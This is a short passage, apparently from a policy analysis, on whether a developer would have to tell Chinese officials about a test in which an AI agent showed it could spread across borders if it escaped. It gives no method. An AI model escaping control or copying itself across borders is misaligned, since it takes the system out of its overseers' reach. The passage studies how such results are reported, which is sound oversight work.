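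The test result is a harder case because it is unusual and the agent could spread across borders if it got out, but it has not harmed anyone so far. Chinese officials could reasonably answer the question about international spread either way, depending on how well they thought the developer had secured the model. They would also depend on the company to tell them about the result, and its clearest duty to report depends on whether the result counts as "abnormal".
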